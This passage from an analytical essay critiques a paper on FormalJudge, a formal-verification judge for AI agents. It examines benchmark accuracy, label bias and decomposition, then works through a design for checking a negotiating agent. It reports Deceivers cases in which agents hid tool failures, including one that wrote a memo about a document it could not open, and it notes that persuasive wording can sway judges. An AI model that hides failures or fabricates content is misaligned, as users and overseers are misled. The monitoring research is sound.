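| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 65% | 66% | 76% |
| VitaBench | 66% | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| Deceivers | 65% | 74% | 75% | 94% |

On VitaBench, FormalJudge's accuracy ranged from 64% to 82% depending on the agent, compared with 59% to 74% for the plain judge and 62% to 76% for the judge that wrote Python. FormalJudge did best for every agent on all three tests.

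Accuracy on VitaBench means agreement with verdicts from language models. According to the main text, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 set these reference verdicts by majority vote, but according to the appendix, Claude Opus 4.5 alone set them. In both cases, the model that served as the judge helped set the reference verdicts, so its own verdicts could share their mistakes.

This affects all the methods in the table, but it may especially favour FormalJudge. The reference model checked each action against a list of ten kinds of fault, such as errors in timing, budget and arithmetic. FormalJudge also breaks the question into parts, so it could agree with the reference model more often for that reason alone. Human labels on a few hundred of the runs would help to settle this.

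The labels for Deceivers don't have this problem, because they come from the way the researchers built the cases. They broke an agent's tools and counted the run as deceptive if the agent gave a full answer anyway without mentioning the failure. In one case, the agent couldn't open a briefing document but wrote a convincing policy memo about its contents. The plain judge called this honest. FormalJudge called it deceptive by combining three facts:

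```
tool_failed and gave_full_answer and not admitted_problem
```

But this formula is almost the same as the researchers' definition of deception, and they only asked the plain judge whether the agent was "honest or deceptive". So part of FormalJudge's 28-percentage-point advantage probably comes from having the right specification. A fairer comparison would give the plain judge the same definition.

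Zhou and colleagues credit the formal proof, arguing that a Python script tests only specific executions, whereas Dafny can prove that a property holds for all possible inputs. That difference is real but hardly matters here, because the facts of one run are already fixed when the solver runs. With three facts set to true, true and false, Z3 evaluates the formula once, and Python would return the same answer. The paper's settings even list Python as the language that Dafny compiles to in this test.

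Splitting the task into small questions is a more likely explanation. The judge writing Python had to produce a script that decided whether the agent was honest, and a script can't easily tell whether a memo admits a problem. FormalJudge asked a language model such questions separately and used code only to combine the answers. Its results with small models fit this explanation. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, it was over 90% accurate on Deceivers runs by a 72-billion-parameter agent, perhaps because the separate questions are easy enough for a small model.

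Researchers could test this directly by keeping FormalJudge's questions and answers but combining them with a line of Python. The paper's appendix describes a similar method, in which a judge extracts facts and then reasons about them in words, but the main results don't include it. The results for NSVIF also suggest that decomposition and ordinary code account for most of the gain.

FormalJudge isn't immune to persuasive text either, although the paper claims it is. A language model still reads the agent's reply to decide whether the reply admits a problem, so misleading wording could affect that decision. The paper attributes most of the remaining errors to breaking down the request and extracting the facts, which language models do. On VitaBench, a language model also helps combine the results, so the final verdict doesn't come from the solver alone.

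When the facts aren't fixed, a solver can also search for cases where two translations of a rule disagree. For example, two language models could translate the rule about hotels separately, one writing "≥" and the other "=". Z3 would then find dates on which the formulas disagree, such as an arrival on 16 March with a check-in on 17 March. A person who knows what the user wanted could quickly decide whether the rule should allow that case. This wouldn't reveal a mistake that both models made.

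### How to choose a design

The following procedure leads to a design for most tasks:

1. Split the objective into separate requirements and decide which have an exact definition.
2. For each exact requirement, find out where the data is. If it is already structured, use a program alone. If it is in prose, have a language model translate it and report anything missing.
3. Estimate how many cases the program has to rule out. If there are too many, ask the agent for a certificate, or settle for a weaker verdict, such as "no better deal found".
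4. Test each translation on cases with known answers, including some just inside and just outside each limit.
5. Give the remaining requirements to a judge, and keep its verdicts separate from the program's.

Suppose a charity's AI agent negotiates with the owner of a hall. The agent may spend at most $1,000 and must be courteous, and the deal must be Pareto optimal. The platform that hosts the negotiation has a record of what each package is worth to the charity and what it costs the owner.

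| Package | Worth to the charity | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| One day | $900 | $400 |
| One day with sound system | $980 | $450 |
| Two days | $1,700 | $1,100 |
| Two days with sound system | $1,780 | $1,150 |

The two sides agree on one day without the sound system for $700. The charity gains $200 and the owner gains $300.

The budget is an exact requirement. If the platform records the price in a separate field, one comparison is enough to check it. If the contract is in prose, a language model has to extract the price, and the checker should not ignore clauses it can't interpret. For example, if the contract includes the clause "cleaning is charged separately", the total is unknown, so the checker should return "unknown" for the budget. Useful test cases include a total of exactly $1,000, a total of $1,001, and a contract with a fee that appears only in the last paragraph.

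The Pareto requirement is also exact, but it is easy to specify wrongly. The earlier test, whether a deal's total value is as high as possible, assumes that the two sides can pay each other any amount. The only package that would pass is two days with the sound system, which has a total value of $630. But the owner would have to be paid at least $1,450 for that package to be as well off as under the current deal, and the charity can't pay that much. The program has to include the budget in this check as well, because it limits which alternatives are feasible.

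For each package, the program calculates the lowest price that leaves the owner no worse off. It then tests whether this price is within the budget and leaves the charity better off. For one day with the sound system, the lowest price is $450 + $300 = $750, and the charity would gain $230 instead of $200. The agreed deal is therefore not Pareto optimal. At $765, for instance, each side would gain $15 more than under the agreed deal. If they switch to that deal and the program runs again, it finds no improvement, so the new deal is Pareto optimal.

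With four packages, a language model judge could do this in words. With 20 optional extras, there would be more than a million packages, and a program would be better. If the extras affected each other's value in complicated ways and there were too many packages even for a program, the agent could supply a certificate, such as a proven upper limit on what the charity can gain without hurting the owner.

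If the platform didn't know the owner's costs, neither a program nor a judge could establish that the deal is Pareto optimal, so the correct verdict would be "unknown". The platform could still privately ask both sides whether they would accept a deal with the sound system for $65 more, as Yang and Nyarko did with revised deals. That might reveal an improvement, but it couldn't show that none exists.

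Courtesy has no exact definition, so a judge assesses it. The judge should read the messages but not the price or the program's verdicts, and should cite a message for every fault it reports. People should first label a sample of conversations to measure how often the judge is wrong. A program can still check any exact rules about courtesy, such as requiring the agent to reply to every message.

The platform should approve the deal only if it passes all three checks. MTVA-Bench gives the task and the conversation equal weight, which is reasonable for comparing models. But if the platform averaged scores this way, a very polite agent could make up for spending $1,001. If one verdict is "unknown", a person needs to examine only that requirement.
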